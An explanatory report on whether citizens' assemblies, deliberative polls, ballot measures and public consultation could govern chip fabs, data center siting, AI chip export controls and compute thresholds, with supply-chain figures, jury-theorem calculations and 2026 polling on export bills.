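# Citizens' Assemblies, Ballots and Public Consultation on Chip Manufacturing and Computing Power

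## The decisions about chips and computing power, and the ways of asking the public

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, along with the specialized chips that supply it. Governments and companies decide where chip factories and data centers go, which countries may buy the most advanced chips, and how much compute a developer may use before legal duties begin. Some proposals would give citizens a say in those decisions through assemblies chosen by lottery, polls in which participants learn about the issue before answering, ballots, and formal consultation. Most experience with these procedures comes from other subjects, such as climate and energy. Whether that experience applies to chips and compute depends on what citizens would be deciding and who decides it now.

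### How a chip gets from design to data center

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also lists AMD and Broadcom, which works with companies such as Google on chips for their own data centers. Most designers don't own a semiconductor factory, or fab, so they hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

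Inside the fab, machines build up circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. In lithography, the step that sets how small those circuits can be, a machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light. Finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths. The finest layers take extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometers; a human hair is at least 80,000 nanometers across. The Dutch company ASML makes this light by vaporizing drops of tin with lasers 50,000 times a second (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *Chip machine maker ASML booms amid supply crunch*). Only a handful of layers need EUV. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines still print most layers of a chip from TSMC's 3-nanometer generation, which matters for the export controls discussed later.

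Each wafer yields many logic dies, the small rectangles of circuitry that do the arithmetic. They need data quickly, so the chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. TSMC sets logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, in a packaging process it calls CoWoS. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, explains that conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. Epoch estimates that fabs make the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging follows about 8 weeks after the die is made. Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron then build the servers, and cloud companies install them in data centers, whose size they usually state in megawatts (MW) of electrical power.

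### Why so few firms control each step

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of concentration along the supply chain, puts its share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all the high-bandwidth memory. Press reports often give TSMC a lower share, such as the 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026 in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers contract chipmaking of every generation, including the cheap chips in cars and appliances. Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

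Nvidia's dominance is harder to measure. The survey just mentioned reports that a single firm has 86% of AI accelerators, while Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the AI computing capacity that the main suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The second figure includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and is probably the better one for questions about who holds computing power.

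Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, and Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total.

Money explains part of this. An EUV machine costs about $200 million and its successor $400 million, and ASML has nearly sold out of the current model through 2027, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. TSMC alone planned to spend $56 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. Time explains the rest. ASML's technology took decades to develop, and chipmakers, toolmakers and chemical suppliers plan together for production five to seven years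 away. A newcomer with a good machine would still have to persuade all of them to change their plans at once.

According to Epoch's data, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The rest of the dies went into products such as phones, personal computers and networking equipment. On those figures, a public decision about a new logic fab would mostly concern a factory for products other than AI chips. The AI share should grow as the next generation of AI chips moves to TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, but asking people about a fab would still be different from asking them about an AI data center.

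### Compute as a point of control

The idea that governments could steer AI through its hardware is recent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) credits a 2018 work by T. Hwang as one of the first to draw out the implications. The 2024 paper, which has nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, is the fullest early statement of the case for this approach.

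The case for governing AI through computing power, or compute, rests on four properties. Compute is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever has the chips can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, so regulators have only a few places to watch. Sastry and colleagues conclude that these properties could let a government see who is building what, influence who gets to build, and enforce rules against those who break them.

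The paper also discusses the drawbacks at length. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and control over compute could endanger privacy or concentrate power. The paper calls those who would exercise this control "policymakers", meaning any authority able to change rules or norms, ideally a legitimate one. Its examples, which do not include ordinary citizens, are national security officials, decision-makers at AI companies, lawmakers, standard-setting bodies and coalitions of governments.

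Two and a half years later, the premise that the chip supply chain is concentrated mostly holds. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the narrow supply chain an asset that governments should preserve. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on it for a scheme to track every new AI chip, arguing that nobody today can build a secret fab capable of making frontier chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the whole approach depends on a concentration that may erode, and argues that the slower technical tools must be ready before it does.

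The worry has some basis. SMIC has made 7-nanometer chips for Huawei without EUV, by exposing layers repeatedly with DUV machines. Tom's Hardware reports that this method takes up to 34 patterning steps where EUV needs nine, and doubts remain about whether enough of the chips work. China still accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML remains the only supplier of EUV machines, and chipmakers' current orders suggest that it will keep its monopoly into the 2030s. But a citizens' panel considering chip controls today could not be sure how long they would stay effective.

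### Five decisions, and who makes them

**Siting and subsidizing fabs.** Manufacturers choose where to build fabs, and governments compete to influence the choice. Sastry and colleagues put the subsidies under the American and European chips acts at $50 billion each. In the United States, the Department of Commerce awards the grants, states add tax incentives, and state and local authorities issue most of the permits. In the European Union (EU), member states supply much of the money, and the European Commission must approve the aid. Funding decisions are therefore national or continental, while decisions about land and water are local.

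**Siting data centers.** American local governments have much more power over where data centers are built. When a developer proposes a site, a city council or county board typically rules on zoning, while state regulators and utilities settle the terms of the power supply. Local voters have recently begun to make some of these decisions themselves. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world were above 100 MW in 2023, so an application for one was new to most councils. In China, by contrast, the central government has designated eight national computing hubs and steers data centers toward western provinces with cheaper clean energy, according to *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025).

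**Export controls.** National executives decide export controls. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and grants the licenses. It prohibited sales of the most relevant AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 the Trump administration relaxed them for Nvidia's H200 chip, and the Bureau now approves shipments case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, who opposes further restrictions. China can still block chips that the United States has licensed. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and Beijing later let only a handful of firms import it. The Dutch government decides which ASML machines may leave the Netherlands. A public consultation in any one of these countries would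 therefore bear only on that government's decisions.

**Compute thresholds and caps.** A threshold attaches legal duties to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which regulators count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. President Biden set the first prominent American threshold by executive order in October 2023. Developers had to notify the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Thresholds set by legislatures have been more durable. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and lets the Commission adjust the figure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, uses 10<sup>26</sup>. A cap would go further and forbid or physically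 prevent larger training runs. Sastry and colleagues discuss one version, a limit on how many chips can be networked together, as an illustration of what is possible, but they disagree among themselves about whether such measures are desirable.

Research agencies decide who gets to use publicly funded computing power, with little publicity. In the United States, the National Science Foundation runs the National AI Research Resource pilot, which pools government supercomputers with donated cloud credits, and the Department of Energy allocates time on its own machines through a separate program. New York has Empire AI, a consortium for its universities, and California is studying a public reserve of computing power called CalCompute. The EU shares supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and Chinese cities have opened more than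 30 computing centers.

Nagar and Eaves calculate that the American pilot offers computing power equivalent to roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By Voronoi's count, Nvidia shipped nearly 600 times that capacity in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Even if citizens had complete control over the public reserve, they would direct only a very small part of the country's compute.

### Five ways of asking the public

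An **opinion survey** asks a sample of the population questions and records their immediate answers. It is cheap and can represent a whole country, but many respondents may never have considered a question on a subject like chip exports before.

A **deliberative poll**, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised, is meant to correct for that. Researchers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Often a control group answers both surveys without the discussion in between, so that researchers can separate the effect of deliberating from that of events in the news. The participants do not have to agree, because the poll measures how their individual opinions change.

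A **citizens' assembly** produces a joint answer. Organizers choose its members by sortition, a lottery usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* describes three phases (learning, deliberation and decision) and a usual size of 50 to 150 people. Its analysis of an OECD database covers 89 assemblies, which on average had 85 members and met for nine days over 17 weeks. Among those that reported a cost, the average was about £758,000. The database also includes 231 citizens' juries, a smaller version that averaged 46 people, five days and £84,000. Governments need not accept the recommendations of either, but Ireland's government must set a timetable for those it accepts and give reasons for those it rejects.

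A **ballot measure** puts a decision to voters. Citizens can place it on the ballot by collecting signatures, or a legislature can refer it. The result is usually legally binding, but some measures are only advisory.

**Notice and comment** is the usual way American federal agencies make rules. The agency publishes a draft, anyone may send comments, and the agency has to respond to the significant ones before the rule becomes final. The agency does not count comments as votes. One engineer's objection that the agency cannot answer may matter more than ten thousand identical letters, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious problem.

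| Procedure | Who takes part | How much they learn first | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | A sample of the population, often a thousand people or more | Nothing beyond the wording of the questions | No |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, usually a few hundred people | Briefing material, discussion and questions to experts, often over a weekend | No |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 50 to 150 people chosen by lottery | Evidence and discussion over several weekends | No, though a government may promise to reply |
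| Ballot measure | Every eligible voter who turns out | Whatever the campaign and the press supply | Usually yes |
| Notice and comment | Anyone who writes in, often companies and organized groups | As much as they already know or choose to read | No, but the agency must answer significant comments |

Only the ballot measure is binding, and it requires no preparation from voters, while the procedures that involve the most preparation produce advice. The choice of procedure also depends on the level of government. American voters can overrule a county's decision on a data center where state law allows it, but they can't vote on a chip export license because the United States has no national ballot measure. Federal agencies do use notice and comment, but the agency that controls exports has wide freedom to skip it. An assembly or a deliberative poll could consider any of the five decisions,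 at any level of government, if whoever makes the decision has agreed to listen.

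## The proposals, and the arguments for and against them

Most proposals to give citizens a say over AI are about how AI systems should behave and who should govern them, and they rarely cover hardware. Only one of the main proposals, for citizens' assemblies on data centers, would put a decision about computing power to the public. The others are still relevant because they contain most of the arguments about whether ordinary people should decide such questions at all, and because some of the processes they propose could consider chips if asked to.

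### Proposals about AI in general

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who helps design citizens' assemblies, has made the most ambitious proposals. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for a global assembly under United Nations authority. It would agree on limits for AI and a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies would turn these into policy for particular countries.

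Three years later, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore doubts that there is time for this and proposes a three-tier process that starts with something much faster and adds the slower parts if events allow. In the first tier, the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which each reach roughly a billion people a month, would have their models ask users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would condense the answers into a draft constitution within months, keeping regional disagreements visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other in online sessions run by AI facilitators and correct what the models got wrong. The third tier consists of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referenda where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace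 the earlier texts.

No court would enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and which states ignore at some damage to their reputation. The plan involves chips only as a penalty. A country or company that refused to take part might lose preferential access to compute or chip supplies, along with joint safety research and diplomatic credibility. Citizens would not vote on export controls at any tier. Restricting chip supplies would also depend on the few governments that control chip exports today, so a global constitution would need the US government's cooperation to impose that penalty.

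Landemore acknowledges that the first tier has weaknesses. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and the models that summarize their answers have their own biases. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She responds that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. This is a fair argument for starting with an imperfect draft, but those corrections took generations, and she proposes beginning with chatbots because there may be only a few years to act.

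In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans serving two-year terms. AI developers write documents, which they call constitutions, that set out the values they train a model to follow. After a three-month briefing, the council would choose three constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organizations and members of the public (a public submission would need 100,000 signatures). Any developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the candidate constitutions but would have no vote.

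Frazier's council would not deal with chips. He also wants legislators to regulate outcomes and pay less attention to a model's attributes, such as its number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). The same objection applies to compute thresholds set in FLOP, so a public that took Frazier's advice might abolish them rather than help set them.

In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Connected by Data, Davies sets out five options drawn from interviews and workshops in mid-2024. Citizens could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports, form an independent global assembly, meet in separate dialogues around the world, or contribute through online tools that combine many people's views. Or the organizers of deliberations on other subjects could add AI to the agenda. All five options concern AI in general. The last is the least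 ambitious and perhaps the likeliest to cover computing power, because an assembly on energy could discuss the electricity that data centers use, and nobody would have to convene a new body.

Democracy Without Borders carries a suggestion by Landemore and John Tasioulas that a global citizens' assembly should replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit alongside them. They argue that a company's commercial interest conflicts with its duty to the public. Boards approve a company's biggest commitments, which at an AI developer include contracts for computing power, so this assembly would be closer to decisions about compute than most. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a similar call for a national assembly on AI. The recommendations behind it also cover national infrastructure, but under a separate heading from democratic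 oversight.

### Assemblies for data centers

The exception is a proposal by Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher on data governance, and Claudia Chwalisz, who runs DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes and designs citizens' assemblies. *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2026) borrows an idea from mining. In the 1990s, mining and energy companies found that communities could stop projects even when they were legal. The companies lacked what came to be called a "social license to operate", the informal consent of those who live with the consequences. Verhulst and Chwalisz argue that data centers now face the same problem because they take water, electricity and land from one place while most of the benefits go elsewhere.

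They argue that a citizens' assembly could help a developer earn that consent if residents meet before the important choices are made. Public hearings tend to favor the most vocal people and often come too late. An assembly would have time to hear experts and work out how to share the benefits, which safeguards to require and how to monitor the effects over the years.

Their evidence that residents can do this comes from a different subject. Verhulst's organization, The GovLab, convened New Yorkers to deliberate on the reuse of data during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Verhulst and Chwalisz report that participants coped well with technical and ethical questions. That's encouraging, but those participants were not deciding whether to live near a large building. The proposal also doesn't say who would pay for the assembly, whether the zoning board would have to follow it, or whether the assembly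 could refuse the project, which are the details that would matter most to a county. Verhulst and Chwalisz say the question is how to build data centers legitimately, not whether they are necessary. Many residents who oppose a data center would want to discuss whether it is necessary, and a license to build means little if nobody can withhold it.

Verhulst and Chwalisz generally prefer local processes to global ones. Their 2025 paper, *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, argues that deliberation most often produces usable results at local and regional level. This fits with local control over zoning for data centers. None of the proposals so far would ask citizens specifically about fabs, export controls or compute thresholds.

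Governments that fund public computing centers often say that they are "democratizing" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the word in *Democratising AI*: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and public control over its governance. Giving researchers computer time widens participation in development. This can conflict with public control, because citizens might decide to restrict access to large amounts of compute, for example to prevent misuse.

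### How much power a proposal transfers

Some of these bodies would only advise, while others would decide. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for this difference, modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It runs from L0, where an authority decides alone, to L5, where a democratic system even controls when and how citizens make decisions. The paper's running example is rules on persuasion by AI, but the right-hand column below applies the levels to a county board that decides on data centers.

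| Level | What the democratic process does | What it could mean for a county's data centers |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The board decides every application itself |
| L1 | Informs the authority | An assembly recommends limits on water use, and the board adopts what it likes |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance | The assembly writes the limits, and the board can reject them only on grounds that it published beforehand |
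| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The limits take effect without a veto, if they are lawful and feasible |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under set conditions | Every application above 100 MW triggers a binding assembly |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen | Citizens' bodies, with checks on each other, decide which applications need an assembly |

Most real experiments are at L1. Ovadya and colleagues put two examples at this level. In Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. Meta's community forums are large online deliberations about its products. Landemore's first two tiers would also be L1, since no government or company has promised to follow the draft. An assembly on a data center would be L1 too, unless the county committed itself to more.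 Frazier's council comes close to L4, because it would sit on a fixed schedule and federal buyers would have to apply its choice. A binding ballot measure also comes close to L4 where enough signatures force a vote.

A higher level isn't always better. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which is L4, but it wasn't designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge a process separately from its level, on whether its participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. Binding an authority to a badly made decision may be worse than letting it decide alone. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether the authority can legally bind itself. For a county board or a licensing agency, that depends on statutes that a citizens' panel cannot change.

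### Affected interests and legitimacy

The simplest argument for participation is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Landemore and colleagues started from this argument in 2023, after a congressional hearing at which Sam Altman of OpenAI and the psychologist Gary Marcus both called for an expert agency to regulate AI and neither mentioned the public. But being affected can't be enough on its own, since almost every decision affects somebody. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process.

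A large data center meets all three. Neighbors can't opt out of a shared aquifer or a regional power grid. Whether a compute threshold meets them is less clear, because its direct costs fall on a handful of developers, and the public benefits only if the rule prevents a harm that is hard to estimate.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it is hard to apply to export controls. An American decision to license Nvidia's H200 affects Chinese developers and their customers as well as Americans, and Dutch rules on lithography machines affect chipmakers across Asia. By that principle, an assembly of Americans is the wrong body and a global assembly is the right one, but no global authority issues export licenses, so a global assembly would have no one to report to. The principle is easier to apply to a data center, because it supports a local assembly, which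 a local board could heed. Governments would also object that they control chip exports partly to disadvantage a rival, and that they don't owe the rival's citizens a vote.

The second argument is about legitimacy, which has two meanings here. Verhulst and Chwalisz mostly mean acceptance. They argue that people put up with a project if they think the decision was fair, so delays and lawsuits become less likely. Political philosophers usually mean that those in power have a right to it. A developer could win acceptance with generous payments and skillful publicity, and a county could decide by a fair procedure and still face protests. Only acceptance is easy to test, and the proposals contain no evidence that an assembly has made a data center more acceptable.

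A small assembly has its own legitimacy problem, because everyone outside it has to accept conclusions from a discussion they didn't hear. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont makes this objection and holds that there can be no democratization without mass participation. In a paper on digital technology and democracy, Landemore writes that choosing deliberation over participation risks elitism, while insisting on mass participation sacrifices serious discussion between individuals. Her three tiers are meant to allow both, by first consulting enormous numbers of people and then letting smaller groups deliberate.

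Even getting enough people to take part is hard. Facebook once put some of its policies to a vote of its users, and Frazier reports that low turnout doomed the effort. Decisions about data centers may draw more participation than platform rules, since people near a proposed site have a reason to turn up.

### Pooled judgment and the jury theorem

A third argument is that many people together may be right more often than a few. Its mathematical basis is a theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, in which a group votes by majority between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority's probability of being right rises as the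 group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

Take 101 voters who are each right with probability 0.55. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of

C(101, k) × 0.55<sup>k</sup> × 0.45<sup>101−k</sup>

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. The sum comes to about 0.84. A rough check shows why. On average 55.55 voters will be right, and the standard deviation is √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. The majority fails only when the number falls to 50 or below, around one standard deviation under the average, which happens about 16% of the time. So people who are individually little better than a coin toss make a fairly reliable group.

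If each voter is instead right with probability 0.45, a majority vote among 101 voters is right only about 16% of the time. MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* states that when each voter's probability of being right is below one half, every added voter makes the outcome worse, so the best jury has one member.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Secret voting doesn't secure it, because voters who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading report. A citizens' assembly creates this situation on purpose by giving all its members the same briefing. Suppose the briefing is sound two times in three, and then each member is right with probability 0.65. The rest of the time it misleads them, and each is right with probability 0.35. A member's average is still 0.55, but the group behaves very differently:

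| Group size | Independent voters, p = 0.55 | Independent voters, p = 0.45 | Shared briefing, average p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 62% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 67% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 67% |

With a shared briefing, the majority's reliability levels off at two thirds, which is how often the briefing is sound. This is an instance of a more realistic jury theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in which a very large group's reliability approaches the probability that its members' shared facts point toward the truth, plus half the probability that those facts point neither way. Mistakes that members all make for the same reason remain however large the group is, because adding members can cancel out only their separate mistakes.

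A briefing can help or harm a group's judgment, depending on how often its members would be right without it. On the numbers above, if each member would independently be right 55% of the time, the briefing lowers the chance that a group of 101 is right from 84% to 67%. If each would be right only 45% of the time, it raises that chance from 16% to 67%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a question about chip exports, but many people start with no information on the subject, which favors the briefing. Discussion among members can also help or harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it gives each person a wider range of sources but makes the members' judgments more alike, because they now draw on the same ones. A varied group has the most to gain from discussion, since its members have more to tell each other.

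Whoever writes the briefing therefore has a lot of influence over the result. In Frazier's proposal, experts from government and industry would prepare the council's training materials, and CAISI would vet them. If those experts shared a blind spot, a council of 1,000 would do no better than his council of 100. Landemore's first tier has the same problem on a larger scale, because a few companies' models would question everybody and then summarize the answers. If those models were slanted, the results could be too, even with a billion responses. She suggests having several models critique each other's drafts, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. The human discussions in her second tier would be a better safeguard.

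The theorem also doesn't apply to questions that have no correct answer. Whether a new data center will raise electricity bills is a question of fact, although the answer may come years later. But two well-informed people could disagree about whether 50 permanent jobs are worth the loss of a farm without either being mistaken. The political theorist Russell Muirhead has raised this doubt about Landemore's work, questioning whether there is a truth for political majorities to find. The reply in the literature is that the theorem doesn't need an eternal moral truth, and that a standard the society had settled on before the vote is enough. A county that had adopted a limit on water use would have such a standard, unlike one whose residents were still arguing about what they wanted it to be.

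### Experts, officials and markets

If pooled judgment can fail, perhaps the people who know most should decide. The philosopher Jason Brennan is the best-known defender of epistocracy, or rule by the competent. He argues that people have a right to competent government, and that most voters know too little to provide it. Chip policy suits his argument because few voters could explain why a restriction on packaging might matter as much as one on lithography.

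The jury theorem can support this side too. Three specialists who are each right 80% of the time, and independently, reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. That is more often than the 101 citizens who are each right 55% of the time, and it would take about 160 such citizens to match the specialists. A group can become less accurate as it grows if each new member knows less than the last.

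David Estlund, another philosopher, gives the best-known reply. He grants that some people judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. A university degree, for instance, may be a poor guide to who would judge a particular question well. Specialists are also less independent than the calculation assumes. People trained in the same methods tend to make the same errors, and many of the people who know the chip industry best work for companies with a stake in the answer.

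Sortition also removes part of Brennan's objection. A voter in a large election has little reason to study export policy, because one vote almost never changes the result. An assembly member with one of a hundred seats, several weekends and access to experts has much more reason to learn. Enlarging a group drawn by lot also need not make it less able, as it would if organizers chose the best judges first and worked down the list. Only evidence from actual assemblies can show how much people can learn in several weekends.

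Landemore gives a different reply, about the division of labor more than competence. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement that called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for society's benefit. She objects that society appears in it only as a beneficiary. She argues that experts can explain what a technology will do, but that everyone should help decide what it is for. She adds that public input can improve the technology itself, as in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, where a model trained on principles from about 1,000 Americans gave less biased outputs in some areas than the standard model. The result is interesting but small, since according to Ovadya and colleagues only one of those principles went into training a model that Anthropic deployed. The experiment also concerned how a chatbot should talk to people, which most adults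 already know something about.

One argument for leaving these decisions to elected officials, even if they know no more than an assembly's members, is that voters can hold them accountable. Voters can remove a county commissioner who approves a bad project, but they have no such power over members of an assembly that has disbanded. Ovadya and colleagues respond that governments move slowly, that politicians may entrench themselves, and that AI companies operate across borders. This response has some force for decisions inside AI companies, but much less for siting and export controls, which governments already decide. On those issues, an assembly would have to supplement the responsible official, who would remain accountable for the decision.

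McGarry (2026) makes a free-market objection to majority rule itself in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance responding to a white paper in which OpenAI called for a democratic process to shape AI's future. He argues that when 50.1% of people agree on something for a while, this is rarely the will of the people, and that governments should leave most questions to families, churches and businesses, which can each reach their own answer. His main example is the Department of Defense's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. McGarry argues that particular officials did this for their own reasons, so it is wrong to say that "we" did it.

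Ovadya and colleagues accept that individuals should make most choices about AI for themselves, except those that have large effects on other people. McGarry similarly concedes that some questions need a public policy and allow only one answer. Whether to build a data center is one of them, since the family next door cannot choose a different answer for its own aquifer. His objection is much stronger against a council that picks three constitutions for AI models when buyers could otherwise choose among dozens. The Anthropic dispute shows that officials may use public power for purposes the public never chose, but supporters of citizens' assemblies would cite that as their reason for wanting assemblies.

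### Whether citizens can set values and leave the means to experts

Many people on both sides would accept a compromise in which citizens choose the goals and specialists work out how to achieve them. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) develops this idea by sorting an assembly's possible tasks into four categories.

The first is to articulate values, including how much risk a society will accept to achieve its aims. Xiyue thinks that assemblies are exceptionally good at this and that their slowness is an advantage. The second is to diagnose a technical incident, which Xiyue would leave to specialists because it requires speed, expert knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. The third is to choose an emergency response. Officials have to do this, but an assembly could set limits beforehand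 on what they may do. The fourth is to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, judged by norms that citizens helped to set.

For computing power, a sensible starting point would be for a citizens' assembly to decide in advance when officials may cut power to a data center. Engineers would find out what had gone wrong inside it, and another assembly could later judge whether the officials had stayed within their limits.

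Values and means are harder to separate than the essay suggests. Xiyue's model for setting values is the French citizens' convention on climate, but the government had already set the emissions target. The citizens proposed policies to meet it, so they were choosing means, and their values came in when they decided who should bear the burden.

Compute thresholds have the same difficulty. Suppose an assembly says society should accept only a small risk from powerful AI, and leaves the number to regulators. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would catch more of the dangerous models than 10<sup>26</sup>, but also more harmless ones, whose developers would have to pay for compliance. The right number depends partly on facts, such as how well training compute predicts danger. Sastry and colleagues regard training compute as only a rough proxy. The number also depends on a value judgment about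 how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a harmless one. A regulator could defend either threshold as faithful to the assembly's statement. To constrain the choice, the citizens would have to see what each threshold would do and say which mistakes they would rather accept.

An assembly reviewing the response to an incident can't judge whether officials overreacted without knowing how serious the incident was, so it needs the diagnosis. If the details were too sensitive to share with citizens during the emergency, they may still be too sensitive a year later. The reviewers would then have to rely on a summary, possibly from the agency under review, and as with the shared briefing, their verdict could be no better than that summary.

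Citizens and experts could instead work in rounds. The citizens say what worries them, the experts propose a few workable options and explain their consequences, and the citizens choose one or send them back. This suits decisions about data centers better than decisions about export licenses, because the consequences are easier to see and don't have to be kept secret. For example, some cooling systems save electricity by evaporating more water. Residents may have a view on whether they would rather strain the aquifer or the grid, even if the choice of cooling system seems like one for an engineer.

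## Opinion surveys on chip exports and data centers

Surveys are the most direct evidence of what the public thinks about these decisions, because pollsters in 2026 asked specifically about chip exports and data centers. Most of the surveys are American, and many of the organizations that paid for them want a particular policy.

### Three bills on chip exports

*Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,023 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit, on June 18, 2026. AIPI asked about three bills then before Congress, describing each in one sentence and giving no argument against it. The last column of the table shows what the bills contained by early December, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

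| Bill | What respondents read | For | Against | Not sure | The bill by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Exporters of advanced AI chips must add checks and report signs that chips are going to banned countries or users | 60% | 15% | 24% | The Commerce Department must require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Companies in allied countries must follow the American rules against selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China | 63% | 14% | 23% | American officials negotiate with allies, then impose controls on foreign companies, which also need US permission to service restricted machines |
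| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress gets stronger oversight of exports of advanced AI chips to countries of concern | 66% | 13% | 21% | Chipmakers may not sell chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months, and Chinese firms face limits on using chips in overseas data centers remotely |

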